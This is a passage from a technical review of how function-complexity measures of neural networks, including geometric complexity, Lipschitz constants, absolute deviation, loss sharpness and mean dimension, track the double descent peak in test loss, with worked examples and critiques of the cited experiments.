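A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions, and in region $i$ it computes $A_i x+b_i$ for some matrix $A_i$ and vector $b_i$. If $n_i$ of the data points fall in region $i$, then

$$\mathrm{GC}(f,D)=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{|D|}\,\|A_i\|_F^2.$$

This is the average squared steepness of the pieces, weighted by the share of the data on each. Take a network with one input, one output and three hidden units,

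$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3),$$

and ten training points between 0 and 5.

| Piece | Slope | Training points | Share × squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | −3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The geometric complexity is 2.3, and the two points on the steep piece contribute more than three quarters of it. If those two points were on the flat piece instead, the same function would have a geometric complexity of 0.5.

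Geometric complexity is an average over data points, so a large batch gives nearly the same value as the full dataset, and tracking the measure during training takes little compute. Small batches are less reliable. Dherin and colleagues found that batches of 128 images gave very noisy estimates in some of their ResNet18 runs.

The formula also shows how geometric complexity differs from a weight norm. Adding a fourth unit, $50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100)$, would greatly increase the weight norm without changing the function between 0 and 5, so geometric complexity would stay at 2.3. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) suggests that this difference may help explain why weight norms predict test performance poorly.

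### Average steepness and worst-case steepness

The Lipschitz constant is a more familiar measure of smoothness. It is the smallest number $L$ for which $\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|$ holds for every pair of inputs. In the worked example it is 3, the steepest slope anywhere. The two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{GC}(f,D)\le \min(k,d)\,L^2.$$

The factor $\min(k,d)$ appears because the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values, and there are at most $\min(k,d)$ of these, each at most $L^2$. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the factor is 10.

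A small Lipschitz constant therefore forces geometric complexity to be small, but the reverse doesn't hold. The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest place in the whole input space, including regions far from any photograph. Test loss is an average over realistic inputs, so an average slope at the data seems a more natural match. Geometric complexity is also practical to compute exactly for any differentiable network, whereas researchers usually have to settle for bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a large network, and these are often loose.

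Because geometric complexity is measured only at the training points, a function can score zero and still fit any labels. For ten training points on a line with arbitrary labels, a staircase function that is flat for a short distance around each point and rises or falls in between fits every label exactly and has a geometric complexity of zero. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent this function with 18 hidden units, two for each gap between points. So low geometric complexity on the training set doesn't by itself guarantee a low test loss. If it does track test loss, that is because training tends not to find staircases, which is an empirical matter. Evaluating the measure on held-out images would be a simple way to check this.

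### The earlier study of sensitivity

Some evidence suggests that trained networks are flatter near their training data than elsewhere. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained a network to 100% accuracy on MNIST and measured the norm of its Jacobian along an ellipse through three training digits. The norm dropped sharply near each digit but stayed level along random ellipses. The number of boundaries between linear pieces also dropped near the digits. The effect is far milder than in a staircase function, but it is of the same kind, and it suggests that slopes at training points understate the slopes in between.

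Their main experiment compared thousands of fully connected networks, up to 65 layers deep and 65,536 units wide, on four image datasets. They varied the depth, width, activation function, initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and kept only networks that fit their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, including 2,160 on CIFAR-10. On all four datasets, a smaller Jacobian norm went with a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. In pairs of networks that differed in one choice, using true labels instead of random ones, data augmentation, ReLU units or small batches reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm. The number of linear pieces worked less well as a measure, since it depends heavily on how many neurons a network has.

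Their measure resembles geometric complexity but differs from it in three ways.

| | Novak and colleagues | Geometric complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Output | probabilities after the softmax | logits before it |
| Data | test images | training images |
| Norm | unsquared | squared |

The choice of output, logits or probabilities, matters most. Suppose a two-class model has one logit $cx$, evaluated at $x=1$. With $c=1$, the logit has slope 1 and the probability has slope 0.197. With $c=10$, the logit has slope 10 but the probability has slope 0.00045, because the model is already almost certain. Geometric complexity measured on the logit rises a hundredfold, while the slope of the probability falls by a factor of more than 400. Adding the same function of $x$ to all the logits can also change geometric complexity without changing any probability, so the measure isn't fully determined by a classifier's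 predictions.

Novak and colleagues also tried the logit version and found that it predicted test performance less well. Dherin and colleagues had a theoretical reason to choose it, because their argument that training lowers geometric complexity uses the logits and the training set. Still, the large 2018 study is only indirect support for geometric complexity. It also provides little evidence about the peak in double descent, because it excluded networks that had not fit their data, leaving only the region beyond the interpolation threshold. Novak and colleagues cautioned that the correlation probably arises because small changes to a photograph rarely alter what it shows, and that it may fail on tasks such as weather forecasting.

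A follow-up, *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020), extended the result to convolutional networks and reported that sensitivity predicts test loss even when measured before training. An untrained network has not been fitted to any labels, so that part of the correlation must come from the architecture and initialisation and can't be evidence about the function that training finds.

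### The ResNet18 width experiment

Dherin and colleagues tested double descent by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at many widths, following Nakkiran and colleagues. They report 18 widths but list 19 (every width from 1 to 14, then 20, 30, 64, 100 and 128). At each width they trained three networks with different random seeds for 100,000 steps, or about 250 passes through the data. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.8 and a batch size of 124, without momentum, data augmentation or a learning-rate schedule. At the end of training they recorded test loss and geometric complexity.

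They report that geometric complexity peaks and falls along with test loss as width grows, and that plotting test loss against geometric complexity instead of width gives a roughly U-shaped curve. In this report's terms, the measure tracks double descent and approximately folds it.

The labels in this experiment were probably clean, since Dherin and colleagues mention no label noise here but state its proportions, from 0% to 25%, when describing their label-noise experiments. But Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau for this network and dataset without added noise. That may be because their ResNets trained for far longer, or because they plotted test error. Dherin and colleagues plotted test loss, which also depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers and can peak where test error is flat.

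The position of the threshold is also uncertain. Dherin and colleagues took the critical region shaded on their plot from Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. The training recipes differ, so the threshold may lie elsewhere in these runs. Rosca's thesis presents what appears to be the same experiment and adds the training loss to the plots. The loss is a better guide to where the networks began to fit their data.

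### How far the two plots go

The two findings are consistent only if geometric complexity and test loss move in opposite directions at some widths. If they rose and fell together at every width, plotting one against the other would give a rising line instead of a U. The left arm of the U consists of networks with low geometric complexity and high test loss. These are plausibly the narrowest networks, which are too small to learn much and so compute nearly flat functions. If so, geometric complexity rises during the first descent while test loss falls, and the two move together only from the bottom of the first descent onwards.

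The data follow a U-shape only loosely. Dherin and colleagues describe the curve as somewhat noisy and draw its trend with a polynomial of degree six. Such a polynomial has seven adjustable coefficients and can change direction up to five times, and the averaged plot has at most 19 points, so the fitted line adds little to what the points show. Only five of the widths are above 14, so there is also little data in the range where large models have to fall on the same curve as small ones.

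Confidence might explain part of the match between geometric complexity and test loss. Suppose a two-class model misclassifies an image by a logit margin of 3, which gives a test loss of 3.05 nats on that image. Doubling all the logits raises the loss to 6.00 nats and multiplies geometric complexity by four, but doesn't change any predicted class. Networks that fit their training data with very large logits could therefore have high test loss and high geometric complexity without having a more complicated decision boundary. Plotting test error alongside test loss would help to separate the two effects. Dividing the logits by a typical margin would also help, and later work on generalisation bounds uses the measure this way.

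Dherin and colleagues have no theorem that predicts the peak. Their main theoretical result, which underlies their argument about training, bounds a network's input slopes using the gradients of its parameters. It doesn't imply that geometric complexity should be highest at the interpolation threshold. In linear regression the peak follows from an exact formula, but for ResNets the evidence is one experiment with one architecture and one dataset. That experiment is also observational, because changing a network's width changes many things besides its geometric complexity.

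### Later work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment or extended it to another architecture. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) says that the measure captures double descent, but cites the 2022 plot as evidence. Rosca had already called for tests with other architectures, activation functions and kinds of input.

The closest recent work uses a different measure or covers only part of the double descent curve. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units on between 100 and 60,000 MNIST digits. They report that ten or fewer units were enough to fit every training set exactly, so they saw only the second descent, and they didn't measure Dirichlet energy in those runs. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) revisits double descent with a measure based on feature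 similarity. The gap is a little surprising, since training 57 ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 takes little compute by current standards. Repeating that experiment at several levels of label noise would show whether the peak in geometric complexity disappears when the peak in test loss does.

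## Nonlinearity, input sharpness and Lipschitz constants in trained networks

Four papers from 2022 and 2023 also plotted function variability against network width, using different measures from Dherin and colleagues but mostly similar image classifiers. All four found a peak at the interpolation threshold. Their measures were how far the function departs from a straight line, how quickly the loss changes around a training image, how steep the function is on average, and how steep it is at its steepest training point.

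### Absolute deviation and the number of linear regions

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so one measure of its complexity is the number of pieces, called linear regions. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, argued that this count is misleading because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. For instance, the three-piece function from the geometric complexity example rises from 0 to 2, falls to −1 and then stays flat. Adding a hundred hidden units with tiny weights to a network that computes it can create a hundred more pieces while barely changing the function.

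Their alternative is absolute deviation. Choose two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ and move along the segment between them. For output $k$, let $a_k$ be the straight line that joins the output's values at the two ends,

$$a_k(t)=f_k(x_0)+t\,\big(f_k(x_1)-f_k(x_0)\big),\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The absolute deviation is the area between the output and this line:

$$\|x_1-x_0\|\int_0^1\big|f_k\big(x_0+t(x_1-x_0)\big)-a_k(t)\big|\,dt.$$

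A classifier has one such area for each class, and Gamba and colleagues combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the three-piece function between 0 and 5, the line joining the ends is $-x/5$. The function is 2.4 above this line at $x=2$ and 0.4 below it at $x=3$, and the total area between them is about 3.86. Adding the hundred extra pieces would barely change this area.

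An algorithm can compute the area exactly. It starts at one end of the segment, calculates how far it can move before each neuron switches on or off, moves to the nearest of these points, and repeats until it reaches the other end. The function and the line are both straight on each piece between stops, so the area there has a simple formula. Earlier methods sampled evenly spaced points and could miss small pieces.

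The choice of segments matters because a random line through the space of possible images mostly passes through noise. Gamba and colleagues used 1,024 closed loops, each connecting copies of one training image shifted around a circle of radius 4 pixels.

They first checked the measure on networks that had to fit increasingly noisy labels, assuming that a harder task needs a more nonlinear function. Deviation rose with the share of wrong labels in almost every comparison, but it did not separate 40% from 60% noise in an eight-layer convolutional network, or 60% from 80% in a ResNet18. The number of regions rose with noise in the ResNet18 but fell in the eight-layer network. Across individual loops, deviation and the number of regions were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27.

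The width experiment used ResNet18s at eight widths from 1 to 64, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels and three random seeds per width. Test error fell up to width 4, rose to a peak at width 16, where training error reached zero, and then fell again. Deviation was low up to width 4, peaked at 16 and fell afterwards, while the number of regions grew with width throughout. Region count and deviation are both properties of the learned function, so measuring the function instead of the parameters isn't enough by itself. The measure also has to capture how much the function differs between regions.

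Gamba and colleagues present deviation as a one-dimensional estimate for comparison with region counts, not as a new measure of generalisation. Deviation can track double descent in ReLU networks, but it can't be the general reason for the peak, because a linear function has zero deviation however steep it is. The minimum-norm solution in linear regression therefore has zero deviation at every model size, including at the threshold, where its test error diverges.

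### Sharpness of the loss around training images

A network that fits a wrong label could pass through the noisy point in a narrow spike and return at once to the true function, like the degree-1,000 polynomial on the Windows on Theory blog. The wrong label would then do little harm. Or the network could give the wrong answer over a whole neighbourhood of the mislabelled image. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) tested which of these happens in image classifiers.

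Gamba and colleagues treated the loss as a function of the input, with the training label held fixed, and measured two quantities at each training image. The Jacobian norm is the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, and it measures how fast the loss changes when the image changes slightly. The Hessian norm is the norm of the second derivatives, and it measures how fast the gradient changes. The full Hessian for a CIFAR image has $3{,}072^2$ entries, about 9.4 million, and most of them describe changes that no photograph would undergo. The team therefore made four slightly recoloured copies of each image, moved a tenth of the way towards each copy, and recorded how much the gradient changed.

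Measurements at a single point can't tell a spike from a plateau, so they also averaged over neighbourhoods. The singular value decomposition writes each colour channel of an image as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Deleting a few of the weakest patterns gives a slightly degraded copy, and deleting more gives a copy further from the original. A chain of increasingly degraded copies forms a path $\pi$ that leads away from the photograph. The sharpness over a neighbourhood is the average along $P$ such paths and over all $N$ training images:

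$$\frac{1}{NP}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{\mathrm{length}(\pi_{n,p})}\int_{\pi_{n,p}}\big\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y_n)\big\|\,dx.$$

Averaging the accuracy and the loss in the same way directly answers the question about spikes, since it measures whether the network still predicts the training label as the image degrades.

Gamba and colleagues trained CNNs of every width from 1 to 64 for 4,000 epochs, with three seeds and without weight decay, data augmentation or batch normalisation (layers that rescale signals during training). On CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, the interpolation threshold was at width 15. Both the gradient and the second derivatives peaked near this width and then fell rapidly as width increased, at the training images themselves and over neighbourhoods of every size. The same happened on CIFAR-100 with no added noise.

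They then separated the correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones. Small networks fitted mostly the correct labels and had close to zero accuracy on the wrong ones. Networks near the threshold fitted both kinds sharply, with the loss rising steeply as the images degraded, especially around wrong labels. Large networks confidently predicted the training label over increasingly large neighbourhoods, whether the label was right or wrong. Large networks therefore fit wrong labels smoothly rather than with spikes.

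Gamba and colleagues suggest that a large CNN improves on test images during the second descent by gaining accuracy around the correctly labelled images, which are 80% of the data, and losing it around the mislabelled ones. It doesn't improve by confining its errors to isolated points. Gamba and colleagues tested their explanation with random labels and with noise confined to some classes. The neighbourhoods around the images are quite small. Each contains degraded versions of one photograph, which they caution are highly correlated with the original and don't amount to validation data. A region that is wide by this standard could still contain very few test photographs.

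The loss gradient has a weakness as a measure of function complexity. For the usual cross-entropy loss it is

$$\nabla_x \ell=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x f_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $f_k$ is its logit, and $y_k$ is 1 for the training label and 0 otherwise. When the network is almost certain of the training label, every $p_k-y_k$ is close to zero, so the loss is nearly flat however steep the logits are, just as the softmax probabilities are. Part of the fall in loss sharpness beyond the threshold may therefore be growing confidence and not a smoother function.

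Gamba and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet18s trained on noisy CIFAR-10 with the Adam optimiser and data augmentation. The threshold moved to width 18, and the sharpness measures again peaked and fell. Over the largest neighbourhoods, the networks were noticeably sharper and less accurate than the CNNs. Test error peaked slightly before the threshold, which they attribute to the coarse steps in model size.

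### The empirical Lipschitz constant

Measuring the logits instead of the loss avoids the factor $p_k-y_k$. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, did this with the empirical Lipschitz constant,

$$E=\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|\nabla_x f(x_n)\|_2^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the greatest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change to the image. An average of this factor over data points can't exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so $E$ is a lower bound. For the three-piece function and its ten data points, $E=\sqrt{2.3}\approx1.52$, while the true constant is 3.

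The measure is a close relative of geometric complexity, which adds up all the squared singular values where $E$ keeps only the largest. On the same data and outputs,

$$E^2\le \mathrm{GC}\le \min(k,d)\,E^2,$$

so if $E^2$ differs by more than a factor of ten between two CIFAR-10 classifiers, geometric complexity must differ in the same direction.

The experiments go beyond the single ResNet18 sweep used for geometric complexity. Gamba and colleagues trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, at widths from 1 to 64 and with up to 20% noisy labels. They used three seeds for the CNNs and five for the ResNets. They also trained Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10. In every case $E$ rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell, along with test error. The CNN threshold was at width 14, and the learned functions became less steep as the CNNs grew from about 99,000 parameters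 at width 16 to 1.56 million at width 64.

They also measured $E$ away from the training images, which would reveal a staircase function. For the CNNs and ResNets, $E$ peaked at the threshold on both unseen test images and random noise, so the lower slopes of large networks aren't confined to their training images.

The measure accounts less well for double descent over training time. $E$ starts near zero in every network. In narrow networks, which do not fit all the data, it soon levels off. Networks near the threshold fit the last labels slowly, and their $E$ keeps growing throughout training. Wide networks fit everything quickly, and their $E$ then levels off at a lower value. But $E$ rose throughout training at every width, including widths where test error fell, rose and fell again. Gamba and colleagues report that only the rate of growth correlates with test error over time. In their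 earlier CNN experiments, the loss gradient did peak and fall during training. Growing confidence would produce this difference, since it shrinks the loss gradient even while the logits become steeper.

All of these results concern slopes at sampled points. For the whole input space, Gamba and colleagues used an upper bound. A linear layer stretches its input by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix $\theta^\ell$, and a ReLU never stretches anything, so

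$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\theta^\ell\|_2.$$

This product also peaked near the threshold for the CNNs and ResNets. They take this as a sign that the true constant depends on width in the same way. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the true constant lies between $E$ and the product, and both bounds can peak while the constant stays flat. To prove that the constant falls beyond the threshold, $E$ at the threshold would have to exceed the product for some wider network, and the gap between the two bounds is usually far too large for that.

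Gamba and colleagues connect their findings with the law of robustness, a 2021 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, but the theorem doesn't imply the fall in $E$ that they found in deep networks. It implies that a model that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has many more parameters than an exact fit requires. This lower bound on the constant falls as models grow, but a trained network can stay well above it. In the experiments of *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026), the bound is $\sqrt{n/m}$ for $n$ examples and $m$ hidden units. The networks had to fit the data while a penalty pushed them towards small slopes, and their measured constant stayed near 5 as the bound fell with width. However, the penalty was only a proxy for the constant, and training did not reach the true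 minimum.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the simpler assumption that the Lipschitz constant of a large network does not depend on its size, which is enough to bound its generalisation error. Beyond the threshold, the measurements are compatible with an upper bound that does not depend on size, but they don't support a constant value. The Lipschitz constant rises before the threshold and falls after it, and a theory of double descent has to explain both changes.

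### The steepest training point

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, object that an average slope is a poor estimate of a Lipschitz constant, which is a maximum. For each network, they recorded the largest and average values of $\|\nabla_x f\|_2$ over the training images, and the product of the layer norms. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the largest slope and the product.

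There is evidence that a network's Lipschitz constant usually lies close to the largest slope on the training images. In a small example with 45 training points on a square, the largest slope at those points was 135.8. A search over a million points of the square found a maximum of 144.2, while the product of layer norms was 389.1. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to those boundaries. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the product of layer norms was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the slope measured on the images. A peak in the product is therefore weak evidence about how steep a deep network is.

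In their main width experiment, they trained five-layer CNNs at 16 widths from 5 to 60 on CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 broader ones. They averaged four runs at each width and trained each network until the gradient of its training loss had almost vanished, or for at most 15,000 epochs. All three numbers rose until the interpolation threshold and fell after it, as did test loss.

For CNNs of the same design on CIFAR-10, they also give values from a single seed:

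| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope on training images | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The slope falls sevenfold between widths 10 and 40, much more than the measurement error. When Khromov and Singh replaced the training images with versions altered to fool the network, the values changed by less than 7%. The table also shows the difficulty with folding. The network of width 5 has about 10,000 parameters for 50,000 images, and its slope of 148 matches that of some network between widths 20 and 30, with more than fifteen times as many parameters. If the slope folded double descent exactly, these two networks would have the same test loss.

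Khromov and Singh also show that the peak can occur without networks scaling up their logits. With cross-entropy loss, a network can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its logits to become more confident, which makes every slope larger. With squared-error loss, it gains nothing by doing this because its outputs have to be near 0 or 1 on the training data. When they trained fully connected networks with squared error on MNIST1D, a small dataset derived from MNIST, the slopes still followed a double descent curve. Larger logits may nevertheless add to the peak's height in the cross-entropy experiments.

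Khromov and Singh also varied the share of shuffled labels in CIFAR-10. At every share, the largest slope rose and then fell as width grew, and its peak moved to wider networks as the share increased. The slope peaked even with no shuffled labels, where Nakkiran and colleagues had found no peak in test error for CNNs trained with SGD. These results don't conflict, because Khromov and Singh, like Dherin and colleagues, plot test loss, not test error. It remains open whether, on clean labels, the slope has a peak that test error lacks.

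In one setting, the product of layer norms and the test loss both started to rise again after the second descent. The networks were fully connected, with widths up to 131,072, and were trained on MNIST1D with cross-entropy. Khromov and Singh suggest a link between this rise and a further peak that theory predicts when the number of parameters is near the square of the number of examples.

They also derive a link between slopes and test loss. Let $\bar f$ be the average of the functions $f_\zeta$ that training produces from different random seeds $\zeta$. The gap between one network and the average at an input $x$ splits into three parts:

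$$f_\zeta(x)-\bar f(x)=\big[f_\zeta(x)-f_\zeta(0)\big]+\big[f_\zeta(0)-\bar f(0)\big]+\big[\bar f(0)-\bar f(x)\big].$$

If $f_\zeta$ has Lipschitz constant $C_\zeta$ and $\bar f$ has $\bar C$, then the first part is at most $C_\zeta\|x\|$ and the last at most $\bar C\|x\|$. The square of a sum of three terms is at most three times the sum of their squares, so

$$\mathrm{Var}_\zeta f_\zeta(x)\le 3\big(\bar C^2+\mathbb{E}_\zeta C_\zeta^2\big)\|x\|^2+3\,\mathrm{Var}_\zeta f_\zeta(0).$$

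A small Lipschitz constant thus limits how much predictions can differ between seeds. In the squared-error experiment on MNIST1D, this variance produced almost the whole double descent shape, while the bias was nearly constant across widths. However, a large Lipschitz constant does not imply high variance, because steep networks could all be steep in the same way and agree with one another. The bound also lies far above the measured variance, though it has the same shape.

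### How much the agreement adds

The four studies are not fully independent. Three come from the same group at KTH in Stockholm. All four rely mainly on CIFAR images, and their CNNs use Nakkiran and colleagues' layer pattern. The measures are also mathematically related. The empirical Lipschitz constant and Khromov and Singh's average and maximum slopes all summarise the same Jacobians, and the loss gradient is the Jacobian weighted by the network's errors. Absolute deviation is the most distinct, but it too must be small when the function is flat, because an output whose slope never exceeds $L$ along a segment of length $h$ has a deviation there of at most $Lh^2/4$. It is therefore unsurprising that when one of these measures falls steeply beyond the threshold, the others do too.

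The agreement is more informative about training recipes. The three studies from KTH all trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, but the interpolation threshold was at very different widths:

| Measure | Training | Threshold width |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Lipschitz constant | SGD, 4,000 epochs | 5 |
| Absolute deviation | Adam, 400 epochs | 16 |
| Loss sharpness | Adam, 4,000 epochs, data augmentation | 18 |

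The peak in the measure moved with the threshold each time, so it occurs where a training procedure can just fit its data, not at a particular network size. A separate group at ETH Zurich then found the same pattern with its own code and a different stopping rule, so a mistake in one set of experiments is unlikely to explain it.

The evidence outside image classification is thinner. In their 2023 study, Gamba and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on translation and found a peak near the threshold, but in that experiment they measured the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the model's confidence.

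The width experiments all plot the measure and the test loss or error separately against network size. They support the claim that the two track each other, but they don't test whether the double descent curve folds into a single curve when one is plotted against the other. The main evidence for folding is still the plot by Dherin and colleagues, which has at most 19 widths. The 2023 sweeps from KTH cover 64 widths for each of two kinds of network. Plotting test error against the empirical Lipschitz constant for these networks would be a much stricter test and would need no new training.

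## Mean dimension, which measures how many inputs interact

Mean dimension measures how many inputs a function combines at a time, whereas geometric complexity and the empirical Lipschitz constant measure how steep the function is. Mean dimension equals 1 for a function that sums separate contributions from its inputs, such as $x_1+x_2^2$. It is higher when the effect of one input depends on the others, as in $x_1x_2$.

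### Dividing up a function's variance

Suppose the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_d$ are random and independent of each other. Any function $f$ with finite variance then splits into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average of $f$. The term $f_1$ is the average of $f$ with $x_1$ held fixed, minus $f_0$. The term $f_{12}$ is the average of $f$ with $x_1$ and $x_2$ held fixed, minus $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_0$. Terms for larger groups of inputs follow the same pattern.

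Because the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of $f$. Write $v$ for that total, $v_u$ for the variance of the term belonging to a group of inputs $u$, and $|u|$ for the number of inputs in the group. The mean dimension is

$$M(f)=\sum_u |u|\,\frac{v_u}{v}.$$

This is the average group size, weighted by each group's share of the variance, and it lies between 1 and $d$.

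The sum is simplest when every input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each term is then a number times the product of the inputs in its group. Such a product has variance 1, so $v_u$ is the square of the number in front. Take

$$f(s)=s_1+s_1s_2s_3.$$

Half the variance comes from a group of one input and half from a group of three, so the mean dimension is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot3=2$.

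### Estimating it by flipping one input at a time

Computing the sum over groups directly is infeasible for a real network. The 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit form more than $10^{236}$ groups. But the mean dimension can also be computed from one number per input, called its influence. To get the influence of input $i$, we change it from $-1$ to $+1$ with the others fixed, square half the resulting change in $f$, and average over the other inputs. The mean dimension is the sum of the influences divided by the variance of $f$, because a group of $k$ inputs contributes its variance to the influence of each of its $k$ inputs.

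For $s_1+s_1s_2s_3$, the calculation is:

| Input flipped | Half the change in $f$ | Average square |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $1+s_2s_3$ | 2 |
| $s_2$ | $s_1s_3$ | 1 |
| $s_3$ | $s_1s_2$ | 1 |

The influences add up to 4 and the variance is 2, so the mean dimension is again 2.

For other kinds of input, the method replaces one input with a fresh random value, and the influence is half the average squared change in the output. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, did this for a network that classified MNIST digits with 98.5% accuracy. The logits had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92, so the network mostly used pixels one, two or three at a time. The probabilities after the softmax had much higher mean dimensions, up to 36 when the random pixels followed the distribution for one particular digit. The softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns sums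 into products that involve many interactions. The choice of output therefore matters as much here as for geometric complexity. Two estimates for the digit 1 were 936 and 4,109, although the true value can't exceed 784, the number of pixels. On random images the probability of a 1 hardly varied, and dividing by a tiny variance made the estimate unreliable.

The independence assumption is a serious restriction for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the function $x_1-x_2$ has a variance of only 0.2. Replacing each input independently gives each an influence of 1, so the ratio of the summed influences to the variance is 10, even though the function has no interactions.

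Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, avoid the problem by measuring every network on random $\pm1$ inputs, whatever data it was trained on. This measure, which they call the Boolean mean dimension, requires no data, but it describes how the network behaves on images that look like static.

### The random-feature calculation

Demyanenko and colleagues first calculated mean dimension for Mei and Montanari's random-feature model, in the same large-size limit, with $N$ tanh units, $n$ training examples and $d$ independent inputs. The label is now the sign of a fixed linear function of the inputs, which physicists call a linear teacher. Training minimises squared error or cross-entropy plus a ridge penalty.

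The trained weights depend on the random data and the random first layer, so the theory has to average over both. The replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, does this in three steps:

1. Give every weight vector a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\,\times\,\text{loss}}$. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the weights that training would find. The properties of those weights follow from the average of $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
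2. Replace the logarithm, which is hard to average, using $\log Z=\lim_{m\to0}(Z^m-1)/m$. For a whole number $m$, $Z^m$ is the constant for $m$ copies of the model trained on the same data, and its average is manageable.
3. Find a formula that holds for every whole number $m$, and let $m$ go to zero in it. Demyanenko and colleagues assume here that all the copies are interchangeable.

The replica method extends a formula from whole numbers to zero, which is not rigorous in general. However, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, note that Mei and Montanari had derived the test loss rigorously before the replica derivation. Demyanenko and colleagues also found that their formula for the mean dimension agreed well with direct estimates from flipping inputs.

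The calculation reduces the trained model to a few averages. Two of them determine the mean dimension: the mean squared output weight $q$ and the variance of the output $Q$. For an activation function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(-z)=-\varphi(z)$, such as tanh,

$$M=1+c\,\frac{q}{Q},\qquad c=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(z)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(z)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. In words, the mean dimension is one plus a constant set by the activation function, times the mean squared output weight divided by the output variance. For tanh the constant is about 0.07. The same formula holds for any independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, so the $\pm1$ inputs are not special.

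Each tanh unit computes a linear function of the inputs plus a nonlinear remainder, and in large problems the remainders behave like independent noise. Rearranging the formula then gives the mean dimension as an average of 1, for the linear part of the output, and about 3.6, for the remainders, weighted by their shares of the output variance. A model with very few units has a mean dimension of 1.18 because the remainders make up only about 7% of its variance. If training produces large output weights but the units' linear parts mostly cancel, the remainders' share grows and so does the mean dimension. It cannot exceed about 3.6 in this model, however large the output weights become.

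With three examples per input dimension and a small penalty, the mean dimension peaked at exactly the same model size as test error, then slowly fell to a low value. The peak was at $N=n$ with squared error, and with cross-entropy it was at the size where the hidden units first made the two classes separable by a linear boundary. Larger penalties lowered the peaks in both mean dimension and test error.

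When each model size uses its best penalty, test error falls steadily as $N$ grows, but the mean dimension still rises to a peak before falling to 1 for very large $N/n$. Test error isn't a function of mean dimension in this case, because models on opposite sides of the peak share a mean dimension but have different test errors.

The linear function behind the labels has mean dimension 1, but the best model's mean dimension is higher. Demyanenko and colleagues explain that a small random-feature model can't represent the linear function exactly. It needs large weights to fit the data, and these amplify the nonlinear remainders. A very large penalty would lower the mean dimension but worsen the test error.

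### Experiments on images

The same group then trained three kinds of model with the Adam optimiser and no early stopping:

| Model | Data | Wrong labels | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 5,000 MNIST digits, even or odd | 0% and 10% | 20 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 20,000 MNIST digits, 10 classes | 20% | 20 |
| ResNet18, width 1 to 20 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 5 |

In each case the Boolean mean dimension peaked close to the model size at which training error reached zero, near the peak in test error, and then settled at a lower value that depended on the task and the model. For the random-feature models on MNIST, this value was above 1, and the mean dimension fell towards it faster when fewer labels were wrong. Using more training images moved both peaks to larger models, as in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues.

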